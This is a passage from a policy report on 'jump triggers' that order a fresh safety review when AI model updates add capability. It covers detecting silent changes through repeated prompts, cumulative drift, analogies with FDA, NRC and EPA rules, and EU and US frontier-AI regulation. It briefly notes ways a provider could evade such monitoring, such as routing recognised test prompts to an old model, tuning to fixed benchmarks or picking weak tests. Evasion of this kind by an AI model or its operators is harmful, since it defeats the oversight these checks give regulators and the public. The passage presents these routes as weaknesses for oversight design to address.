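Like the invented company's rule, the capability trigger works only if somebody runs the benchmarks. The other two triggers could prompt somebody to run them. If the company had to log C's browser, agent software and larger token budget, it could also require a quick capability test whenever it logged such a change. Somebody would then have tested C and found its score of 63.

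Abraham and Bucknall say their numerical thresholds are illustrative and leave open which behaviours should count. They warn that a provider could optimise for the fixed prompts while its model changes in other ways. Rotating the tests, or giving qualified outsiders private ones, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

Six of the nine providers also have terms that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it, so *Silent Updates* recommends legal protection for good-faith outside testing in the public interest. Without such testing, the component trigger depends almost entirely on the provider's honesty, since outsiders can't see a routing rule or most system prompts.

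### Detecting a change by repeating the same prompts

Outsiders can still detect many changes from a model's answers. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so one different answer is weak evidence of a change, and the tester has to compare the whole distribution of answers.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends a fixed set of prompts many times, for a total of 800 short requests. The system converts each answer into a list of numbers so that it can measure how far apart two answers are. A few hours later, it repeats the requests and measures the distance between the old and new sets of answers. It then mixes the two sets and splits them at random many times. If the random splits rarely produce a distance as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

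Leshin and colleagues tested the system on models they ran themselves. It detected a switch to a different model, a newer version or a compressed copy at the next hourly check, but took 18 checks to detect a cut in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method. It uses prompts for which two possible first words are almost tied, because even a tiny change to the weights can change which one the model produces. Sending five such prompts three times each is enough for a check. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

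They measured accuracy on deliberately altered copies of small open models, using a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their method scored 0.9, while the closest rival that also used only the model's answers scored 0.88 at a cost of $67 a year. In a 23-day trial on 53 commercial services, they identified lasting changes in eight. One of these changes matched a public notice from the host Together AI, which had redirected the name of a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion.

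Frequent checks need a strict standard of evidence. A test with a 1% false alarm rate, run every hour, would raise about 88 false alarms a year. Leshin and colleagues therefore add up the evidence from successive checks before declaring a change.

A detected change may not be a gain in capability. In one case, Leshin and colleagues' system flagged a model after its host had switched hardware because a machine failed. A method that examines only the first word of a response may also miss a larger computing budget that leaves that word unchanged. A provider could also recognise the test prompts and send them to the old model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that is harder to recognise, but it requires an authentic copy of the model for comparison, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models.

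*Cryptographic attestation* would give stronger evidence. The provider would run the model inside protected hardware that signs each answer with proof of the exact weights and software. Ristea and Mavroudis consider this the stronger defence against deliberate concealment, but the provider would have to cooperate, and the necessary equipment is not yet in place at commercial scale. For now, repeated prompts are more practical, and evaluators can use them to decide when to run a proper capability test.

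### Would a log of every change be too long to use?

Providers change their systems so often that a complete log could overwhelm both those who write it and those who review it. For two months, Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names and recorded the code that OpenAI returned to identify the system behind each answer. Across 69,600 answers, OpenAI returned between 37 and 223 different codes for each name, and dozens even for dated snapshots, so a full review for each new code would be impossible.

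In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) argues that American agencies should have a "material-model-change trigger", which would specify when an update to an AI system requires a new public process. Caputo supports this even though the paper also describes how accumulated procedure can make government harder to oversee. For example, changing one number in a US air quality standard took three years and 700,000 public comments.

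Graded duties address much of this objection, because most changes would need only a log entry, which software can write. Far fewer seem to affect behaviour enough to require new documentation. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) monitored 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. At that rate, a company with 20 services would update its documentation about 17 times a year, and only some of those changes would lead to a re-evaluation.

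The monitoring study found no changes in OpenAI's 19 services. One of these, the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, later produced 129 different codes in Ristea and Mavroudis's study. The two studies covered different periods, and the first flagged only large shifts, but the contrast suggests that many technical changes have little effect on a model's answers.

Even so, a reader could easily miss the one entry that matters in a log of 223. A company should decide in advance which kinds of change prompt a capability test. It can log a server replacement without testing. Further training, a new tool, better agent software or a larger token budget should prompt a short test of the dangerous skills it might improve. The full review should follow only if that test shows a jump.

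Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist the extra cost and loss of flexibility, but note that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that businesses using a model test each update before adopting it, as they do with ordinary software. This would catch updates that break a business's own product, but a shop with a customer service chatbot has little reason to test whether the model has become better at hacking.

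### Models that anyone can modify

All of these duties depend on one company controlling the model. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the weights, so anyone can download it, retrain it and give it new tools. The gpt-oss-120b model in *SIA* is open-weight. Somebody could repeat that work on private hardware, and neither the original developer nor a regulator would have logs to read or a service to monitor.

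Companies that host a model can also change it. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 hosted versions of Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had released, for less than $1 per check. Eleven gave a different distribution of answers from the released weights. Of the 37 suspected changes in the later monitoring study, 34 affected open-weight models. When Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply.

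With open weights, anyone can keep an exact copy of the reference model, retest it years later and compare a hosted version with it. Large hosts could also log their changes and monitor drift, though small hosts may not be able to afford a full re-evaluation. *Silent Updates* leaves the extension to open-weight models for future work.

The developer of an open-weight model can't rely on a later trigger to correct a mistake, because it can't recall copies people have already downloaded. Its review before release therefore has to cover what the model could do if other people gave it further training, strong agent software and large computing budgets.

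## Stopping small updates from adding up to an unreviewed leap

A company that compares each version only with the one before can miss a large gain in capability, even if it logs every change and tests every version. The total gain from a series of updates, each too small to trigger a review, is called *cumulative drift*.

Suppose each monthly update improves a model by the equivalent of 1.5x effective compute, and a 4x gain triggers a full review. Whether these updates trigger a review depends on which earlier model the company compares each new version with.

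| Update | Gain over the previous release | Gain over the last fully reviewed model |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5x | 1.5x |
| Second | 1.5x | 2.25x |
| Third | 1.5x | 3.4x |
| Fourth | 1.5x | 5.1x |

The middle column never reaches 4x. If the company relied on it for a year, its model would gain about 130x without a review. The last column passes 4x at the fourth update, which triggers a review. Smaller updates only postpone the review, so at 1.1x each, the fifteenth would trigger it. As long as the company tests before release, no model on sale can be 4x or more beyond the last reviewed one.

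### Which earlier model to use

Statisticians know this problem from drug trials, where they call it *bio-creep*. If each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last approved one, a series of approvals can end with a drug much worse than the first. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated the same process for medical AI that a manufacturer keeps updating.

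The simulated software decides whether a patient has a disease. It is scored on the share of sick people it detects and the share of healthy people it clears. An update is acceptable if it improves at least one score and lowers neither by more than 5 percentage points. In the first simulation, each update lowered one score by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which score fell. Each update was acceptable compared with the previous version, but every two updates lowered both scores by 1.25 points.

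Accuracy fell steadily when a regulator compared each update only with the last approved version, but comparing each update with every previously approved version limited the decline.

In another simulation, the proposed updates improved for fifteen rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. Comparing each update only with the first version did about as badly as approving everything, presumably because even a much worse update still looked good beside the original. The last approved version was the best reference in this simulation, so using it does not always cause harm. It fails when changes keep going in one direction, as changes in AI capability usually do.

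These simulations are about falling accuracy, whereas a jump trigger has to catch rising capability. A company can't simply copy the policy of comparing with every earlier version, because after enough progress every new model would be far enough ahead of the oldest one to need a review. But one lesson carries over: the reference should change only after a full review, never just because a small update passed a quick test.

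### Keeping the last reviewed model as the reference

The simplest remedy is to compare every update with the last fully reviewed model, as in the table's last column. Anthropic's 2025 policy did this and also set a six-month limit.

The company then has to keep the old model usable and find a test that suits both models. If the old model fails every task and the new one solves them all, the company can tell that there was a jump but not how large. This rarely matters for the trigger, which should have started a review long before the models were so far apart.

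### Running totals and accumulating errors

A company that no longer has the old model could keep a running total of the gains it measures with each update, but each measurement would add its own error to the total.

Suppose the company uses fresh tasks for each update and measures each gain with a standard error of 3 points. Some errors are too high and others too low, so they partly cancel, and the standard error of the total after *n* updates is:

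3 × √*n*

If the company adds up the measured changes from twelve updates, the total has a standard error of about 10 points, so the 95% margin of error is about 20 points in either direction. Comparing the twelfth update directly with the reviewed model would keep the standard error at about 3 points and the margin at about 6, because the company makes only one measurement.

Errors don't accumulate if the company gives every version the same test once and compares each score with the ones before and after it. If the fifth update gets a lucky score, its measured gain is too high, but the sixth update's is too low by the same amount. The measured gains therefore add up to the difference between the first and last scores.

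Errors that always go in the same direction are worse. If a tight token budget lowers each measured gain by half a point, the total is 6 points too low after twelve updates. The most damaging error is recording every statistically insignificant gain as zero. If twelve updates each add 2 points and none of the gains is statistically significant, the running total is zero even though the model has gained 24 points.

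### Detecting a slow rise with a cumulative-sum chart

Factories have long used a *cumulative-sum chart* to notice when a machine slowly goes out of adjustment. It is a running total with two changes, which keep random errors from building up indefinitely. After each update, the company adds the measured gain and subtracts a small allowance. If the sum falls below zero, the company sets it back to zero:

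new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + measured gain − allowance)

Suppose the allowance is 1 point and the company investigates when the sum reaches 8. Six updates have measured gains of 3, −1, 4, 2, 1 and 5 points. The sums after each update are 2, 0, 3, 4, 4 and 8, so the sixth update triggers an investigation. If each gain has a standard error of 3 points, none of them is statistically significant by itself.

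If each update really adds 2 points, this chart takes about seven updates on average to raise an alarm. If the updates add nothing, it raises a false alarm about once every 40 updates. A company could get fewer false alarms by setting the alarm at a higher sum, but it would detect real gains later.

The allowance also makes the chart slow to detect very small gains. If each monthly update adds half a point, the chart takes about two years on average to signal, by which time the model has gained 12 points. A cumulative-sum chart is therefore useful for deciding when to run a large direct comparison, but it can't replace one.

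### Calendar limits, pre-approved ranges and safety margins

A *calendar limit* requires a full review after a fixed time, whatever the tests show. It catches gains that the tests missed, and outsiders can easily check whether the company met the deadline. Many companies already have some kind of schedule. Anterola and colleagues cite a METR count in which nine of twelve published safety policies included requirements on how often to test.

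The weakness of a fixed review schedule is that models don't improve at a steady rate. With one 1.5x update a month, a model gains about 11x in six months. If the company starts releasing two updates of that size a month, the model gains about 130x in the same period. A company whose models have barely changed still has to repeat the review, for little benefit.

A *pre-approved range* lets reviewers decide in advance which updates need no new review. They might allow more post-training on the same kinds of data, but no new tools and no more than 10 million tokens per task. To justify this, they should test the model at the edge of the range, with the largest token budget and the best tools permitted.

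A range that lists only the permitted changes can fail, because a permitted kind of training may produce an unexpectedly large gain. The range therefore also needs a limit on the result, such as a score no more than 10 points above the reviewed model's. This limit must always be measured from the reviewed model. If each update is instead allowed 10 points above the previous version, drift can continue without limit.

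With a *safety margin*, a company reviews a model when it reaches a fixed score below the danger level. If the company thinks a model becomes dangerous at 60 points, it can review the first version that reaches 50, however small the last update was. A series of small updates can't avoid this review because the threshold doesn't depend on an earlier model's score. But the company has to know roughly what score is dangerous, and the margin works only once. Once the company releases a model that scores 50, nearly every later version will also reach the threshold, so the company needs another rule to decide which of them to review.

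### When a review resets the reference

After a full review, the new model becomes the reference and the count starts again. At 1.5x a month, the company reviews the fourth, eighth and twelfth updates. The twelfth is about 130x beyond the original model, but the company has looked closely at the risks three times by then.

This works only if reviewers judge each time whether the model is safe in its own right. If they conclude only that the fourth update is "similar in risk" to the original, and later that the eighth is similar to the fourth, nobody has judged the total change from the original to the eighth. Quick reviews cause the same problem if they reset the reference, because the company can then keep postponing a full review. Anthropic's current policy carries some of this risk, because a risk analysis in a system card is enough to reset the reference.

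A company can avoid this by keeping two earlier models for comparison. It uses the last fully reviewed model to decide when the next review is due. At each review, it also compares the newest version with an older model that stays the same from review to review, so that reviewers can see the total gain since that model.

The company should also keep a separate reference model for each danger. If a jump in hacking skill leads to a review of hacking alone, the new model becomes the reference for hacking, but the reference for biological weapons should remain the last model whose biological risks the company fully reviewed. Otherwise, frequent hacking reviews could hide a slow rise in biological ability.

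### Medical devices and chains of similar products

Regulators in other fields have dealt with accumulated change for decades. Most medium-risk medical devices in the United States reach the market through a procedure called 510(k). The manufacturer must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the *predicate*.

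A manufacturer that changes its cleared medical device needs a new clearance if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. FDA guidance tells manufacturers to compare the changed device with the version the agency last cleared, not just the version last sold. Small changes therefore count together, as they do when an AI company compares each update with the last reviewed model.

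This rule is sound between clearances, but each newly cleared device can serve as the predicate for another, even one from a different manufacturer. The FDA cleared DePuy's metal-on-metal ASR hip implant through a chain of predicates that went back decades, without requiring a clinical trial of the implant. DePuy recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed early replacement surgery.

The FDA's review of the ASR hip implant was a comparison with similar devices. If an AI company's reviews only compare each new model with its predecessor, small changes could likewise add up to a large one that no review has assessed, even if the company chooses the right reference each time.

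The FDA also considered pre-approved ranges for software that learns from new data. It had previously approved only "locked" algorithms, which do not change after approval, and had reviewed updates separately. In 2019, it proposed a process that would let a manufacturer submit a list of expected changes and a protocol for checking them. Once the FDA approved both, the manufacturer could make those changes without asking again. In 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve such plans.

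Feng and colleagues pointed out that the 2019 proposal did not specify how a protocol should work, and that manufacturers would have good reason to list as many changes as the FDA allowed. Because mistakes become more likely as a manufacturer tests more updates, their stricter policies set an error budget for a whole series of tests. One policy limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. In simulations, it did this without greatly reducing the chance of approving good updates.

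AI companies could use both the advance plan and the shared error budget. But the FDA must approve a medical device plan. An AI company that writes and approves its own range has the same reason to make it wide, and no regulator to stop it.

### Nuclear plants and the 10% rule

A US nuclear plant may change its equipment and procedures without permission if the changes stay within limits set by the regulation 10 CFR 50.59. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission introduced the current limits in *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999). Until then, an operator needed approval for any change that might increase the probability or consequences of an accident. The agency concluded that reading this rule strictly caused a lot of work with no clear safety benefit. Operators now need approval only for changes that would cause "more than a minimal increase" in either.

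The NRC considers an increase in the radiation dose from a possible accident "minimal" only if it uses up no more than 10% of the margin between the plant's current calculated dose and the legal limit. The new dose must also stay within any stricter guideline the NRC has set for that kind of accident.

In one of the agency's examples, an accident would give people at the edge of the site a thyroid dose of 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose), and the limit is 300. The margin is 275 rem, and a change can add as much as a tenth of that, 27.5 rem, without approval. An operator has to apply for approval to make a change that would raise the dose to 65 rem. In another example, workers in the control room would receive 4 rem and the limit is 5, so the allowance is only 0.1 rem.

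The allowed increase in dose shrinks as the dose nears the limit, and an AI company can similarly shrink the permitted capability jump near a danger level. But the baseline for comparison moves after every change. Under the rules still in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, operators must compare a change with the plant's safety report "as updated", which describes the plant after all earlier changes.

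Suppose the calculated dose for an accident with no stricter guideline starts at 25 rem, and the operator makes seven separate changes that each use the full 10% allowance. The calculated dose rises to about 168 rem, which uses up more than half of the original margin, and the NRC has not approved any of the changes in advance.

The moving reference can also lead to needless approvals. Suppose one change lowers the dose from 50 rem to 20, and a later change raises it to 50 again. The second change adds 30 rem, which is more than 10% of the 280-rem margin, so it needs approval even though it only restores the original dose. Some commenters on the draft rule objected to this. A company that compares AI models with the last reviewed one avoids the problem, because releasing a weaker version in between does not change the reference.

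Operators don't have to calculate how a change affects the frequency of accidents. If the effect is so small or uncertain that nobody can reasonably conclude that accidents have become more frequent, they may treat it as no increase. Rounding small increases to zero in this way makes a running total unreliable.

The NRC's draft would have required operators to report how each change affected the probability and consequences of accidents, so that staff could watch for a "cumulative effect of minimal increases". Many commenters called this burdensome and unnecessary, and the NRC dropped the requirement. Operators must still keep the safety report up to date and submit a summary of their changes at least every 24 months. An advisory committee told the NRC that the 10% figure "lacks sufficient justification", although the NRC's staff and the industry both supported it.

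The best-known failure under this rule came from one large change. In 2009 and 2010, Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant without prior NRC approval. The new generators soon wore unexpectedly, which the NRC attributed to vibration caused by design changes, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem*. The plant stopped running in 2012 after a small radiation leak and closed permanently in 2013.

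The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014) examined whether Edison should have asked for approval. The investigators found "no assurance" that the NRC had been right to accept that Edison didn't need approval, according to The Hill's *Nuke regulator faulted for California plant oversight*. A former NRC official told them that a full review might have revealed the flaw, Utility Dive reported. The investigators also found that NRC staff had documented only two reviews of the plant's safety report updates in ten years, although the plant had submitted six updates. The NRC later included the investigators' criticisms in its own review of the lessons from San Onofre.

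At San Onofre, the operator decided for itself that its change needed no approval, as AI companies usually do, and the regulator paid too little attention to the reports that might have revealed a problem. Both weaknesses matter for AI, though the case isn't evidence that small changes added up to an accident. AI models also change much faster than nuclear plants, so with monthly updates, a report every 24 months could cover two dozen versions.

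The NRC now wants to give operators more freedom. A July 2026 proposal would let them use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase is minimal, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). They could also change some calculation methods that the agency previously had to review, if they had an acceptable programme for checking those methods. The proposal was probably still pending in late October, because *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) then described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulation completed under the same presidential order.

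Numerical estimates could make it easier to add up the effects of many changes, but this helps only if someone is required to do it. If operators can also change their methods, the figures could become harder to compare, just as old scores become less useful when an AI company adopts a new test harness.

### Air pollution and projects split into pieces

A large industrial plant in the United States needs a demanding permit before making a change that would significantly increase its emissions. For nitrogen oxides, a significant increase is 40 tons or more a year. A plant that wants to add 60 tons could try to avoid the permit by splitting the expansion into two projects of 30 tons each. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore counts projects together if they are parts of one larger project.

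It is difficult to decide which projects to count together. In a 1993 case about a 3M research centre in Maplewood, Minnesota, the EPA listed several signs that a company had split a project, including several applications for minor permits within a short time, how the company funded the work, and what it said about its plans. The agency later adopted a narrower test, which it confirmed in 2018. Projects count together only if they are "substantially related", and the EPA presumes that projects three or more years apart are separate.

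Under this test, a plant can add 30 tons of pollution a year with one project and another 30 with an unrelated project the next year, for a total of 60, without the major permit. Congress had already closed this gap for some of the areas with the worst smog by requiring that a plant's net increases in certain smog-forming chemicals be added up over any five consecutive calendar years. Once the total passes 25 tons, a further increase no longer counts as too small to matter, whether or not the projects are related.

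The smog rule suits AI better. Two teams may separately improve a model's programming skills and give it a browser, but a hacker can use both improvements at once. A trigger should therefore count every change to the product, whether or not the changes belong to one project.

The effects of small AI updates are harder to add up than pollution from separate projects. Two projects that each emit a ton of pollution emit two tons together, but a browser and better programming skills might each add 3 points to a model's hacking score and add 12 when combined. If the company tests the complete product against the last reviewed version, it measures the combined effect directly. It also gains nothing by splitting a large update into four small ones, because the total difference is the same.

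### A combined rule over one year

Suppose the invented company starts a new year with a model that it fully reviewed in December. The model scores 40 on its hacking test, and experts think that a score of 80 would be dangerous. The company compares every update directly with the last fully reviewed model, using the same test and the best tools for each. It orders a full review if any of these conditions is met:

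- **Jump:** the gain is at least 10 points, or at least a quarter of the distance between the reviewed model and the danger level, whichever is smaller.
- **Calendar:** six months have passed since the last full review.
- **Range:** the update includes a new tool, a larger token budget or another change that the last review did not cover.

Only a full review resets the reference. The table treats the scores as exact, but a real company would apply the limit to the upper end of each gain's uncertainty range.

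| Month | Score | Gain over previous release | Gain over reviewed model | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 41 | 1 | 1 | 10 | Release |
| February | 42 | 1 | 2 | 10 | Release |
| March | 42 | 0 | 2 | 10 | Release |
| April | 43 | 1 | 3 | 10 | Release |
| May | 44 | 1 | 4 | 10 | Release |
| June | 45 | 1 | 5 | 10 | Calendar review |
| July | 48 | 3 | 3 | 8.75 | Release |
| August | 51 | 3 | 6 | 8.75 | Release |
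| September | 54 | 3 | 9 | 8.75 | Jump review |
| October | 56 | 2 | 2 | 6.5 | Release |
| November | 57 | 1 | 3 | 6.5 | Range review, for a new browser |
| December | 60 | 3 | 3 | 5.75 | Release |

No update adds more than 3 points to the previous release, so a company that compared only successive releases would have reviewed none of them. The 9-point gain in September is below the original limit of 10, but it triggers a review because the limit fell to 8.75 as the model got closer to the danger level. In November, the score hardly changes, but the June and September reviews did not consider what an attacker could do with a browser.

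In December, the company also compares the newest model with its anchor, the model it reviewed a year earlier. The gain is 20 points, half the original distance to the danger level. Another 20 points would reach that level, so at the same pace the company has about a year to prepare stronger safeguards, or less if progress speeds up.

If each full review takes a month, reviews under the combined rule take up three months of the company's year. With only a fixed reference and a 10-point limit, the company would have done one review, in August, and released the browser in November without another. It could save time by limiting the November review to the dangers a browser might increase, as long as it reset the reference only for those dangers.

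The limit of a quarter is a judgement, like the NRC's 10%. A company could defend it by showing how much a model can improve before the next test and how uncertain the danger level is. If the true danger level were 65 instead of 80, the December model would be only 5 points away, and the rule would still have allowed its release without a review.

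## How jump triggers compare with compute and benchmark thresholds

The hypothetical company wrote its combined rule for itself. Governments also have to decide which AI models need oversight, and they have mostly chosen compute or absolute thresholds. No government has published a jump trigger that specifies a reference model and a set gain in capability, though the European Union's rules come close.

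### The European Union's compute threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe systemic risk as specific to the most advanced models. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk, using different criteria.

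The count is cumulative, so later training adds to the total. But a model can cross the compute threshold only once, and the treatment of later versions depends on who makes them. According to *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, further training by the original developer never creates a new model. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that most fine-tuning will use less than that. If the other company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it should use a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk, according to the law firm Freshfields.

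If a developer trained a model using 6 × 10²⁵ operations, another company would have to train it further using more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations before the EU treated the result as a new model. This rule compares a model with an earlier one by training compute rather than capability. Better agent software would not count, because it involves no further training of the model.

### The EU Code of Practice and its reference model

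Developers can voluntarily follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to show that they comply with the Act. The Code calls for light tests at trigger points throughout a model's life, based for example on time, training compute or user access. It requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market, and another when certain conditions for updating its Model Report are met. The developer doesn't have to repeat the parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

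The Code lists those conditions in Measure 7.6. A developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case that the risks are acceptable. One example is a material change in capabilities, whether from post-training, new tools or more computing power per answer. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months, with some exceptions.

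These conditions would cover the browser, agent software and larger token budget that raised version C's score, even though its name didn't change. Small changes should also count together, because the developer has to check them against the argument in its last report. But the Code sets no numerical threshold for a "material" change, so developers can disagree about whether an 11-point gain qualifies.

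An appendix to the Code comes closer to a jump trigger. It defines a *safe reference model*, usually one whose risks the developer has fully assessed and found acceptable. A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it raises no materially different risks, scores no more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and has no other known difference that would make it more dangerous. The developer then doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety framework and Model Report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, or bring in outside evaluators, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).

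This works like a jump trigger in reverse. The full duties apply by default, and the developer must show that the capability gain was close to zero to avoid some of them. However, a developer could avoid those duties by using a test too small to detect a real improvement.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. The total includes operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

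SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough for a new report. A company could write a 10-point jump trigger into its framework, and the law would then require the company to follow it. The company could also choose a phrase as vague as "significantly more capable".

This freedom is deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law relies on companies to create suitable practices and disclose their evidence, while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

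New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train, as well as models distilled from one of these at a cost of more than $5 million. Distillation can transfer much of a large model's ability to a small one with little compute, so developers could easily avoid a threshold that didn't account for it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, including in how it treats modified models. The act is due to take effect in January 2027.

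### The reaction to Claude Mythos Preview

The US federal government responded to a jump in capability without a rule requiring it to. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release because of its hacking skills. Senior federal financial officials met the heads of major US banks within days, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that called the model a "step-change" in capability. Anthropic gave dozens of organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in critical software.

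The group praised Anthropic's restraint but argued that little would compel the next developer to act the same way. It called for independent assessment before release, based partly on *safety cases*, in which a developer presents structured evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

A compute threshold would not have singled out Mythos Preview. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) notes that GPT-4 and similar models were already above the EU's threshold. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so by 2026 crossing that threshold no longer distinguished an alarming model from an ordinary one.

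President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. The order told agencies to develop a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities and to set a threshold for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". That release may come well before the public launch.

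The order ruled out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. Ten days later, however, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The resulting shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that companies could hardly regard the programme as voluntary after this.

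Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, described the approvals as an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported. The government was reacting to large gains in capability, but companies could not know in advance how large a gain would lead to restrictions.

### What is known about the August framework

The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August 2026 but kept it private. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that it was still unpublished on October 13. Most of what is known about it comes from people briefed at the White House.

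According to people who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the developer would have to store the model in a high-security environment, limit its employees' access and keep detailed logs. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials asked for models as close to launch as possible, not early checkpoints.

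The threshold is classified, and the government shares it with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director has said the agency wants access to "all" models but has not said which companies are taking part.

On the public evidence, the framework doesn't contain a jump trigger. The order describes an absolute threshold for hacking ability. "State-of-the-art" is a relative standard, but it compares a model with the best available models, reviewed or not. A company far behind the leaders could therefore double its model's ability without qualifying, and a leader could qualify with a tiny improvement. Outsiders can't rule out that the NSA also compares successive versions.

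Critics have questioned what the order covers and who applies it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that major developers could decline to take part and that the criteria could be too narrow. Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* collects proposals to test for biological and other dangers as well as hacking, and to include models that companies use only internally. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

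### The three kinds of trigger side by side

| | Compute threshold | Absolute threshold | Jump trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the answer comes | Before training starts, if the plan holds | After testing the new model | After testing the new model and the reference model |
| Cost | Very low | Tests on one model | Tests on two models, plus storage of the old one |
| Accuracy | A weak guide to danger | The most direct guide, if the danger level is right | Shows that the old review may be out of date, not that the model is dangerous |
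| Gains from post-training | Misses most of them | Catches them if they carry the model over the line | Catches them if they are large enough |
| Ease of checking | Easiest, from records of chips and spending | Requires access to the model and the test | Requires access to both models and equal elicitation |
| Ways to avoid it | Distillation and more efficient training | Weak testing, or stopping just below the line | Weak testing of the new model, or a flattering choice of reference |

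The differences in cost are smaller than they look. Running the reference model as well might double the cost of a test on an existing cyber range, but the extra cost is tiny for a company that spends many millions on training. Designing good tests costs more, but a company would need those tests for an absolute threshold too.

Timing is a bigger disadvantage for triggers based on tests. By the time a company measures a jump, it already has the model, and someone could steal it or staff could start using it internally. The company can reduce this delay by testing checkpoints during training, but it can't run those tests before training starts.

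### The case for counting compute

The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's capabilities but thinks a threshold that includes it is the most suitable approach for now. Compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number, which developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission makes this argument for a lower threshold of 10²³ operations, which helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose, and it may use benchmarks for that decision in future. The same advantages of compute apply at 10²⁵.

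Caputo adds that compute thresholds suited regulators when companies made progress mainly by training larger models. Governments could track the scarce chips and energy this required. They could also predict roughly what a training run would produce, and place the burden on large companies instead of users. A regulator with few staff still benefits from a clear cutoff, because it can't test every model to find the ones that deserve attention.

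The main objection to compute thresholds is that the link between compute and capability keeps changing. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after, both below California's threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would bring more harmless models above it. The threshold would become less accurate unless the government kept adjusting it.

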